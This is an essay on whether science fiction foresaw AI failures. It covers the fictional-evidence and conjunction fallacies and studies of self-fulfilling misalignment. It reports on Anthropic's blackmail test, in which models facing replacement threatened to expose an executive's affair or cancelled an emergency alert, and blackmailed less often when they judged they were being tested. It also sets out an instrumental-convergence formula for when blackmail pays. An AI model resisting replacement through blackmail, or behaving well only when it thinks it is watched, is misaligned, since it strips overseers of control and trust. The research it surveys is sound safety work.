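Suppose there are 50 ways for an AI system to fail, and each of 100 authors picks one at random and writes a story about it. The chance that one author misses a particular failure is 49/50, or 0.98. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance that at least one story describes it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose AI systems could fail in 50 ways, and 100 stories each describe one of them, chosen at random. Together the stories would cover about 43 of the 50 failures, even though their authors had no insight. When a real system later failed in one of these ways, a reader could usually find a story that had described it in advance. With 600 stories, the chance that a given failure appears in none of them is below one in 100,000.

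A single match is therefore weak evidence of insight. Even if insightful authors were certain to describe a given failure, a match would be only 1.15 times as likely under insight as under luck (1 ÷ 0.87). A reader who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of insight from 50% to about 54%.

The calculation assumes that each story contains exactly one failure, that all 50 failures are equally popular, that authors choose independently, and that the list includes whatever goes wrong in reality. None of these assumptions holds for real fiction. Correcting some of them would raise the result, while correcting others would lower it.

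| Change to the assumptions | Chance that a given failure appears at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Only 20 of the 100 stories are original and the rest copy them | 33% |
| Half the stories are about revolt and the rest are spread evenly over the other 49 failures | 64% for each of the 49 |
| Each story contains three different failures | 99.8% |
| The failure is so dull that only one story in a thousand uses it | 10% |

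Science fiction writers often copy one another. Slocombe's *What science fiction tells us about our trouble with AI* finds a great many stories in which AIs conquer or secretly control society, and relatively few in which they cooperate with people. Because of this repetition, the literature contains fewer independent guesses than its size suggests, which makes a coincidental match with real events less likely. Counting loose matches makes one more likely. If each of 100 independent stories has a 2% chance of depicting a particular failure, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If a reader accepts any of five similar, equally likely failures as a match, that chance rises to more than 99.99%.

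### Why a plot is not evidence

Stories have to hold an audience, so they are a poor sample of likely futures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has spent much of his career arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, described this problem in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people replied by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought these replies did harm, even though they offered support for his argument.

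Yudkowsky begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that film-makers don't show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, although that may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for this taste for drama isn't enough, because a storyteller has to commit to one outcome instead of spreading probability over many, as a forecaster can. In his parody, a hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Novelists can't write like that or tell the reader "I don't know", so their plots contain many guesses that nobody has had to defend.

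He also objects to the way films introduce ideas into a discussion. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. A claim as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* might take 100 bits to single out from about 10³⁰ possibilities. After 98 bits only four possibilities remain, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to narrow the field to those four. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules has skipped that step. The question also leads people to think about armies and victory instead of the many different kinds of mind that engineers might build.

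Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who came from the most advanced era and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

His argument is convincing against anyone who treats a plot as a case study. It is weaker when a plot contains reasoning, because a reader can check that reasoning separately from the story, as Wiener did with "The Monkey's Paw". According to *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), this benefits the public, because fiction lets people examine a frightening scenario and dismiss it, or consider a fear that first sounded far-fetched. That benefit depends on which scenarios writers supply, and they mostly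 supply dramatic ones. A critic who dismisses a risk because it sounds like *The Terminator* commits the same fallacy of reasoning from a film.

### Detail makes a story convincing and less likely

Yudkowsky complains that the details of a plot come bundled under a short label, as if they were one claim. Probability theory explains why that matters. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

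because whenever both happen, A happens. Psychologists call a breach of this rule the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether added detail makes a forecast seem more likely. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and published the results in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

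The effect was smaller on a question about oil. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. Canadian students made a similar error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They put the probability of such a flood at 2.2%, but the probability of one caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

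No individual forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each group saw only one version of a question. The longer version may have told people about a route to the outcome that the others had not thought of. That is a good explanation of the error, but the group with the short question should still have allowed for every route. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) defended their wider research against the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had argued that such biases are not really biases. They replied that people also make large errors about plain frequencies. Wording does affect how often people make the error, though. In the 1983 work, 65% of respondents to one question thought that men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack were more common than men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 were in each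 group, only 25% made the mistake.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky connects the Istanbul result with futurists who write long, plausible histories of the future. If a plot depends on ten independent developments and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Readers who look back on an old story drop the details instead of adding them. The details that make *R.U.R.* persuasive include organic robots, a lost formula and a world without births, but someone who wants to credit Čapek with foresight has to ignore most of them and keep only the idea of machines acting together against people.

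### What the writers missed

Science fiction missed much of what was distinctive about the AI of the 2020s. Fictional robots could usually cook, clean and calculate, but many spoke stiffly. Real AI developed in a different order. In late 2022 the first version of ChatGPT could write a sonnet or a sympathetic letter but fail a simple logic puzzle, and no company sold a robot that could reliably tidy a kitchen. The weakness in logic faded quickly. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, reports that leading models could already beat people at some mathematics and coding tasks, although Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, put their ability to plan "at the level of a child". Bengio expects AI to keep developing unevenly, without the single threshold shown in films.

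Machines in fiction also tend to know the truth, and either tell it or, like HAL, hide it for a reason. Language models can invent things without any motive and state them as confidently as facts. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stone that part of the reason is that babies learn by acting on the world, whereas AI systems take in huge amounts of information passively and get no such feedback on what is true.

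Few writers imagined engineers training a machine to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Their fictional engineers usually give a robot rules or build a brain that becomes conscious. Writers were also wrong about who would have access. A fictional AI typically belongs to a laboratory, a government or a spaceship, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public and had hundreds of millions of users within two and a half years.

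There are exceptions. Leinster put a logic in every home. In Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995), two men train a neural network on literature so that it can sit an exam. *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) has a machine that writes books by shuffling words, and its inventor has worked out how often each part of speech occurs in real books. Swift was mocking the learned projects of his day, and a large enough library will contain a forerunner of almost anything. A few exceptions don't show that fiction as a whole anticipated these features, and the same standard has to apply to the celebrated matches.

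Stanway reaches a similar view in the serious appendix to her joke. She writes that twentieth-century authors did not imagine several kinds of planet that astronomers now know well, such as hot Jupiters, which are giant planets very close to their stars. At least one astronomer, Otto Struve, did suggest such planets in 1952. Stanway credits the successes to extrapolation from known physics and from trends already under way, such as the steady growth of communications. Extrapolating in this way takes more skill than guessing luckily, but much less than prophecy would.

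### Hopes and fears in 300 works

If writers drew more on old human concerns than on engineering, the same few themes should recur. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the ideas in them into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of a much longer life is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, freedom from work with the fear of becoming redundant, the satisfaction of every desire with the fear that people will no longer need one another, and power over others with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners. Control links each hope to its fear, because people get the benefit only as long as they stay in charge.

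Cave and Dihal classified ideas but did not score them as predictions, and they warn that these ideas may be quite detached from the real technology. Their sample mixes novelists with scientists and journalists, so it can't show what storytellers in particular foresaw, and their claims cover only English-language Western narratives. Their categories are also very broad. The Hugging Face attack fits "uprising", but almost any incident in which software acted against its owner would fit too.

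A follow-up, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), put the eight ideas to 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 55% were familiar with the idea that AI could make people redundant, and 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues worry that this image draws attention to armed robots and away from algorithmic bias, in which a system treats some groups of people unfairly. Only fourteen people mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or a television series. Fourteen people are far too few to generalise from, but their answers fit the idea that the public remembers a small and unrepresentative part of what writers produced.

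### Matches that include the cause

A defender of the writers can accept most of this and still point to a pattern that random guessing does not explain. In the best stories, a person gives an instruction that covers only part of what they want, and a capable machine pursues that part at the expense of everything else. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) separates subtler works such as *2001* from the robot uprisings of pulp fiction, and observes that serious writers on AI risk emphasise indifferent machines more than hostile ones.

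Luck is a less plausible explanation if a story must also get the cause right. Suppose each failure could have any of ten causes, and writers pick the cause at random too. The chance that at least one of 100 stories pairs a given failure with its true cause is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. But with 600 stories, it rises to 70%. The famous matches are also weaker on cause than on outcome, since Čapek's robots and Herbie misbehave for different reasons than OpenAI's agents and GPT-4o do.

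Better evidence comes from people who picked out the pattern before the failures occurred. Wiener identified literal wish-granting as a danger of automation in 1960, when there were hardly any misbehaving learning machines to compare it with. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and scored higher on average than human players. Hindsight can't explain Wiener's choice of warning, although he took it from a tale about magic and worked out how it applied to machines himself.

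Early fame also offers some protection against hindsight selection. *R.U.R.* and *2001* were famous for decades before anyone had AI agents to compare them with, so nobody picked them out of obscurity because they matched. If readers are choosing among about twenty famous stories, the chance of a lucky match on any given failure is only a third.

Writers may have learned the pattern by watching people. The science fiction author Ted Chiang criticized those who expect AI to turn on humanity, telling Stone that they were attributing to it the "growth-at-all-costs" values of startup founders. But careless managers and employees who cheat to meet targets existed long before computers, and a writer who understood them could describe a machine's failure correctly while knowing little about machines.

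### A fair test

Only a systematic count could show whether fiction as a whole did better than luck. A researcher would choose stories by a rule that ignores fame, such as taking every story about a thinking machine in two named magazines between 1940 and 1960, and would fix a list of failures and causes before looking at any real incidents. At least two readers, working separately, would record which of them appear in each story, including failures with no modern counterpart. Other people would apply the same list to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, and the researcher would compare how often each failure appears in the stories and in the records.

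If 200 stories each depicted one of 50 possible failures, chosen at random, each failure would appear in about four stories. If the ten failures that proved most common in reality appeared in an average of twelve stories each, and the other forty in an average of two, the writers would have done far better than chance. If both groups averaged four, they would have done no better. But chance is easy to beat, and newspaper articles and engineers' essays from the same years would provide a stricter base rate.

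Incident collections depend heavily on what journalists report, which favours dramatic failures. No database will record human extinction. Today's readers also know what has already gone wrong, which may bias how they code the stories. One remedy is to code the stories now and compare them only with incidents from the next five years.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, did something like the first half of this test, though they wanted material for testing how robots and AI models would behave. They asked a language model to list works in which a machine makes an ethical decision, recall each decision, and label the reasons for the bad ones. The analysis covers 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was a misinterpreted instruction (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation, meaning harming some people for a greater total good (14.6%), conflicting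 goals (11.9%) and poor judgement of risk (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. Biased data, a major concern about real systems, is not among the ten most common reasons, the tenth of which accounted for only 0.3%.

Misread instructions and conflicting goals therefore make up more than a quarter of the moments, compared with 4% if the moments were spread evenly over 50 reasons. That favours the writers only slightly. A language model is best at recalling the works that people discuss most, so the sample has the bias that a fair test should remove. The model also made mistakes, including giving the wrong motive for the nuclear strike in *The Terminator*. The full list of 824 works includes 95 scientific books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The study makes no comparison with incident records.

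Sermanet and colleagues conclude that the most common failure in fiction does not match modern AI. Human raters approved of only 21.2% of the fictional machines' decisions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the raters on 79.4% of possible answers, and on 95.8% when given a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws. But the test used only three raters and 51 questions drawn from six works. Gemini also only judged answers, and a model that can identify the right answer may still fail to act on it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

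Researchers can code stories by hand on a large scale. *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025) describes several such projects by interface designers, including one in which Troiano and colleagues examined 340 science fiction films for ideas about shape-changing objects. It is unclear whether anyone has compared a coded collection of stories with records of AI incidents.

Even a careful comparison would have trouble telling whether the stories predicted the incidents or influenced them. Both the arithmetic and the test treat the two as independent, but many engineers grew up reading science fiction, and developers train language models on text that includes it. If a model misbehaves partly because its training data included stories about HAL, the resemblance is real, but it isn't evidence that Clarke and Kubrick foresaw anything.

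## The case that fiction influenced the machines and their makers

Stories could have helped to cause what they described in two ways. Engineers and researchers may have carried ideas from fiction into their work. A language model may also learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the stories in its training text, and from decades of argument about them, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. General Motors wanted the motorways it forecast, but novelists did not want the machine revolts they described, so any such influence was accidental.

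### What the builders had read

Alan Turing listed the machine chapters of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that learning machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's book. I. J. Good warned about such machines in 1965. He added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that the genre was sometimes worth taking seriously. Joseph Engelberger, who developed the first industrial robot with the inventor George Devol, credited his interest in robots to Asimov's stories.

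The heads of today's AI companies mention fiction too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he was influenced by Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machine minds look after a rich and peaceful society. Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed one of these novels in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI presented GPT-4o with a lifelike voice, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

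These statements show what people read, but they show very little about what the reading changed. Turing based his argument on the claims that machines could learn, would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and it would still stand if his lecture had left out Butler. Engelberger's robot, the Unimate, started work in a GM factory in 1961 as a single arm that lifted hot metal castings, and Asimov's laws had no part in its design. The Culture novels are hopeful, so they might explain why someone wanted to build an AI, but they don't explain why an AI would flatter its users or cheat on a test. There is also no comparison group, because hardly anyone in the field grew up without seeing a film about robots.

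*Culture in the Code* (2026) argues more broadly that Silicon Valley's origin stories probably owe most to mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English. It says that such stories make some arrangements of power seem natural and limit which futures people can imagine, and that the technology industry has marginalized Indigenous, feminist and Black traditions of speculative writing. This is plausible as cultural history, but it doesn't connect any particular book with any particular machine failure.

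Stories could also have become less accurate by influencing the people who build AI. An engineer who remembers HAL may take more care over conflicting orders, and if that care prevents the failure, the story's warning will look mistaken. Fiction may have had more effect on which failures researchers test for, since someone has to invent the situations in which a model might misbehave.

### A blackmail test in an invented company

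Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in June 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, reports that the company tested sixteen models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In the main scenario, a model with access to an invented company's email reads that the company is about to replace it and that the man behind the decision is having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* gives a range of 65% to 96% across the leading developers.

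The researchers had deliberately left the models little choice but to accept replacement or resort to blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that real workplaces offer many other ways to respond. In a more extreme version, an executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Most models were willing to cancel it when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's aims. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived". The percentages measure how models behave when they have few other options, so employers can't use them to estimate how often an AI assistant would blackmail anyone.

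The test has nearly the same plot as *2001*, in which HAL also acts preemptively to avoid being disconnected. It is not clear whether Anthropic's researchers had the film in mind, but when a test resembles a familiar story, a model that has read the story may act out its ending.

One result from the same study is evidence against the idea that the model was simply play-acting. In a version where Claude Opus 4 was instructed to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. If it had only been playing a villain, one would expect it to blackmail at least as often when it recognised the scenario as fictional. It may instead have behaved well in those runs because it had concluded that it was being observed.

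### Training models on different accounts of AI

A direct way to measure how text influences a language model is to change the text it is trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of the question. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). They trained each one on roughly 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied only the text about AI.

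Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI. This took out 9.3% of the main collection, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They trained further models on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a hard choice and behaves either badly or well. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

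The researchers then asked each model what it would do, as an AI, in thousands of short situations with two options each. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification, or secretly loyal to the AI's own values while deceiving the people who check it. The questions came from writing about AI safety. The researchers wrote no matching documents for 1,503 of them, which were based on a textbook, so these held-out questions test whether models apply what they learned to new situations.

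The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives results for the main questions, asked again after post-training (the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
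| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. They cut misaligned choices to a fifth of the ordinary rate, worked equally well on held-out questions, and still had an effect after post-training. Removing the discussion of AI helped less. Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones.

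After post-training, one result contradicted the hypothesis. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices (21%) than the model trained on ordinary text (34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to find and correct. But when they added the bad examples only in the final 1% of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training. Nobody has a firm explanation for why the effect depends on timing. If early exposure does help, the old robot stories could have made today's assistants slightly safer, since they are mixed in with the rest of the training data.

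Some of the gap between the ordinary model's 45% and the 31% result may also exist because the ordinary model handled the question format badly, rather than because it had learned to misbehave. Each question has two options, and the researchers presented it in both orders, so a model that answered at random or always chose the first option would score 50%. Tice and colleagues report that the ordinary model had the strongest bias towards one position. The 74% and 9% results are too far from 50% for guessing to explain.

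Other results from the study complicate the idea that fiction in particular is responsible. Tice and colleagues tried training on stories alone, including classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that the more successful documents closely resembled the test. On a separate personality questionnaire, the model trained on little text about AI scored worse than the ordinary model on traits such as manipulativeness, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to chance.

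The models were small and far less capable than the best of their time. They answered multiple-choice questions and could not have carried out the blackmail test, which requires reading a mailbox and writing emails. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 had turned to blackmail. They started with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as that meant to improve Claude's skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on habits from pretraining. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude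 why*, a shorter version for the public, reduces these to two: post-training caused the behaviour, or it merely failed to remove it.

Kutasov and colleagues favour a gap in safety training as the explanation for the misaligned behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the blackmail test the model works alone and uses tools. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been causing the behaviour, it should have become more common.

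In a test that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do. They think the name Claude ties the model more closely to the character that safety training has given it.

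They tested this by training the model to predict different behaviour from AIs. They had a model write stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many showed an AI dealing calmly with ordinary but difficult conversations. The narrator often explained the AI's reasons and state of mind. Training on fourteen million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through further training by trial and reward.

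Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is partly because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The stories worked better for Anthropic than for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models, wrote stories that explained the AI's reasons, and got its best result when it mixed the stories with documents that stated the principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and they suggest that any collection of stories in which AIs are kind and ethical might be enough.

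### Whether the cure reveals the cause

Even if good stories cured the blackmail, bad stories may not have caused it. A cure can work without reversing the cause, as when a driving course reduces accidents caused by icy roads. Kutasov and colleagues found another cure that involved no stories. They trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this material reduced misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, from 22% to about 1%. About thirty million tokens of examples in which Claude resisted temptations like those in the tests reduced it only to 15%.

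The success of good stories in reducing blackmail is only weak evidence that bad stories caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that good stories had a 90% chance of reducing blackmail if bad stories were the cause, and a 75% chance if something else was, because almost any thoughtful ethical text helps. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability that bad stories were the cause from 50% to about 55% (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75)). To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a remedy that works only if fiction is to blame.

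The filter that Tice and colleagues used can't single out fiction either. It removed every document that mentioned names such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, but also every document that mentioned OpenAI, Redwood Research or large language models. It also removed any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". One discarded article was a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore measures the effect of removing nearly all writing about AI, and nobody knows how much of that fall came from removing fiction.

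Safety research may well be a source of the behaviour. It describes deception, sabotage and resistance to shutdown in more practical detail than most novels do, and the test questions came from such writing. If it turned out to be the main influence, researchers would have helped to cause the behaviour they were warning about. Ordinary fiction about people is another possible source, since a model could learn from it, without any stories about machines like HAL, that someone who knows a damaging secret and is about to lose their job might turn to blackmail.

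Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs through science fiction. In a post on X, which Leistner quotes in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Anthropic blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That text could include essays, forum arguments and research papers as well as stories.

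The headlines attributed the explanation to Anthropic but left out its qualifier, "most likely". Leistner's headline blamed "evil AI" stories, as did Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) also describes the remedy as stories about AIs in the same kind of trap, although Anthropic's stories were deliberately about other things. The article later concedes that the explanation may be incomplete. Silicon Canals is closer to the evidence, noting that Anthropic's work did not isolate science fiction as the proven cause or rule out explanations other than imitation.

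Invented text can mislead a model. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics made up an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously fake papers, after which language models told people asking for medical information that the disease was real. Those models picked up a false fact, but a habit of behavior may be harder to pick up. Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens of artificial documents to change one.

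### A motive that needs no stories

The main rival explanation is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. A switched-off machine can't fetch coffee or cure a disease, so a capable system with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown even without a fear of death or any exposure to fiction. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same useful steps.

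The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose a model's goal will succeed with probability *p* if the model keeps running and *q* if the company replaces it. Let *V* be the value the model places on the goal, *s* the chance that blackmail prevents the replacement, and *c* the weight the model gives to the wrongness of blackmail. Blackmail then serves its purposes when

s(p − q)V > c

If *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, the model gains 0.35*V* from blackmail. It will refuse only if it thinks blackmail is bad enough to outweigh about a third of the value of its goal. This holds for any goal the model is more likely to achieve by staying on. In this picture, safety training works by raising *c*, which would explain why advice about ethics worked so well.

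Some models gave almost exactly this reason. In examples published by Kutasov and colleagues, a model assigned to serve American interests reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from doing so, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. But fictional machines such as HAL argue the same way, because their writers had worked out the same logic. A model's output would look similar whether it had copied the reasoning from a story or worked it out independently.

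Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* doubts that AIs will develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let them evolve by blind natural selection. It compares current development to the domestication of animals, since designers choose which systems to keep and favor cooperative ones. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that AIs will be selfish by nature, but it has less force against instrumental convergence, which requires only a goal and the ability to plan.

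Other evidence shows that models can go wrong with little influence from stories about AI. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and some of those models began to make threats when discussing unrelated subjects. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that one said AIs should enslave humans and rule the world. Tice and colleagues trained their own models on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the one whose earlier training had included very little text about AI, and the good examples gave no protection. Fiction might explain why a language model acts like a cornered villain, but the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points in 2016 exploited a badly chosen score without having been trained on any text.

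An experiment could separate imitation from instrumental reasoning by varying both a model's training text and its motive for blackmail. Researchers would train one model on text that includes safety research but no stories of AI misconduct, another on text that includes the stories but no safety research, and a third on all the text. Each model would have to be capable enough to take the blackmail test. In one version of the test, the replacement system would abandon the model's goal. In the other, it would pursue the same goal equally well, so *p* would equal *q* and the model would gain nothing from blackmail.

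If the models are imitating fiction, removing the stories should make blackmail much rarer, and blackmail should persist when the replacement shares the model's goal. If they are reasoning about their goals, removing the stories should make little difference, while a replacement with the same goal should nearly eliminate blackmail. Anthropic's 2025 study included a test close to the second half of this experiment. When researchers explicitly told models that the replacement shared their goals, blackmail fell substantially but did not disappear. This suggests that the goal accounts for much of the behaviour and that imitation may explain the rest, though a model might also have doubted the assurance.

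Nobody appears to have run the first half. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated Tice and colleagues' results either, even though the team released its models, data and test questions. Training one of those models cost about $35,000. A model capable enough for the blackmail test would cost far more to train, and the experiment needs at least three.

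## How accurate futurists have been

Unlike novelists' warnings about thinking machines, futurists' predictions often name a year or decade, so they can be checked later. Published hit rates vary widely, even for the same person. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave himself a hit rate of 86%, and a later reviewer gave him 7%. Some people conclude from such figures that futurists do about as well as anyone could expect, and others that they are hardly worth reading. The two groups disagree more about how to score predictions than about what happened.

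### One hundred innovations by 2000

Herman Kahn became famous as a nuclear strategist at the US research organisation RAND and later helped to found another, the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

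After the century ended, Richard Albright assessed Kahn and Wiener's list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate each forecast separately on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant "Oops", and a 5 ("What?") meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

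The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst to cheap missile defence, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging and mining, and human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener had listed once for hours or days and again for months or years.

The pass mark could give odd results. A forecast that six judges rated "Okay" and two rated "Not Yet" would fail with an average of 2.25, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. One that four judges rated "Bingo" and four rated "Not Yet" would pass with an average of exactly 2.

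Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. For example, if 45 of the 100 forecasts were correct overall and 15 were about computers and communication, only about 39% of the other 85 would have been correct. Kahn and Wiener therefore seem to have been good at forecasting computing but little else. Albright wondered whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made computing easier to predict.

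Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the list again for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. He thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that rating the forecasts again would add little, so he discussed what the ratings mean without independently checking them. He noted that averages don't really suit ranked categories, though he guessed that this made little difference to the overall result.

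His main criticism was about Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. This is ambiguous, because each estimate was only that an innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000. But they then listed another 25 innovations that they called less likely, and described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%. If the 25 were less likely than the 100, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the 100 more than 83%.

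The Brier score shows how costly that confidence was. A forecaster who gave 90% to all 100 items and got 45 right would average

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

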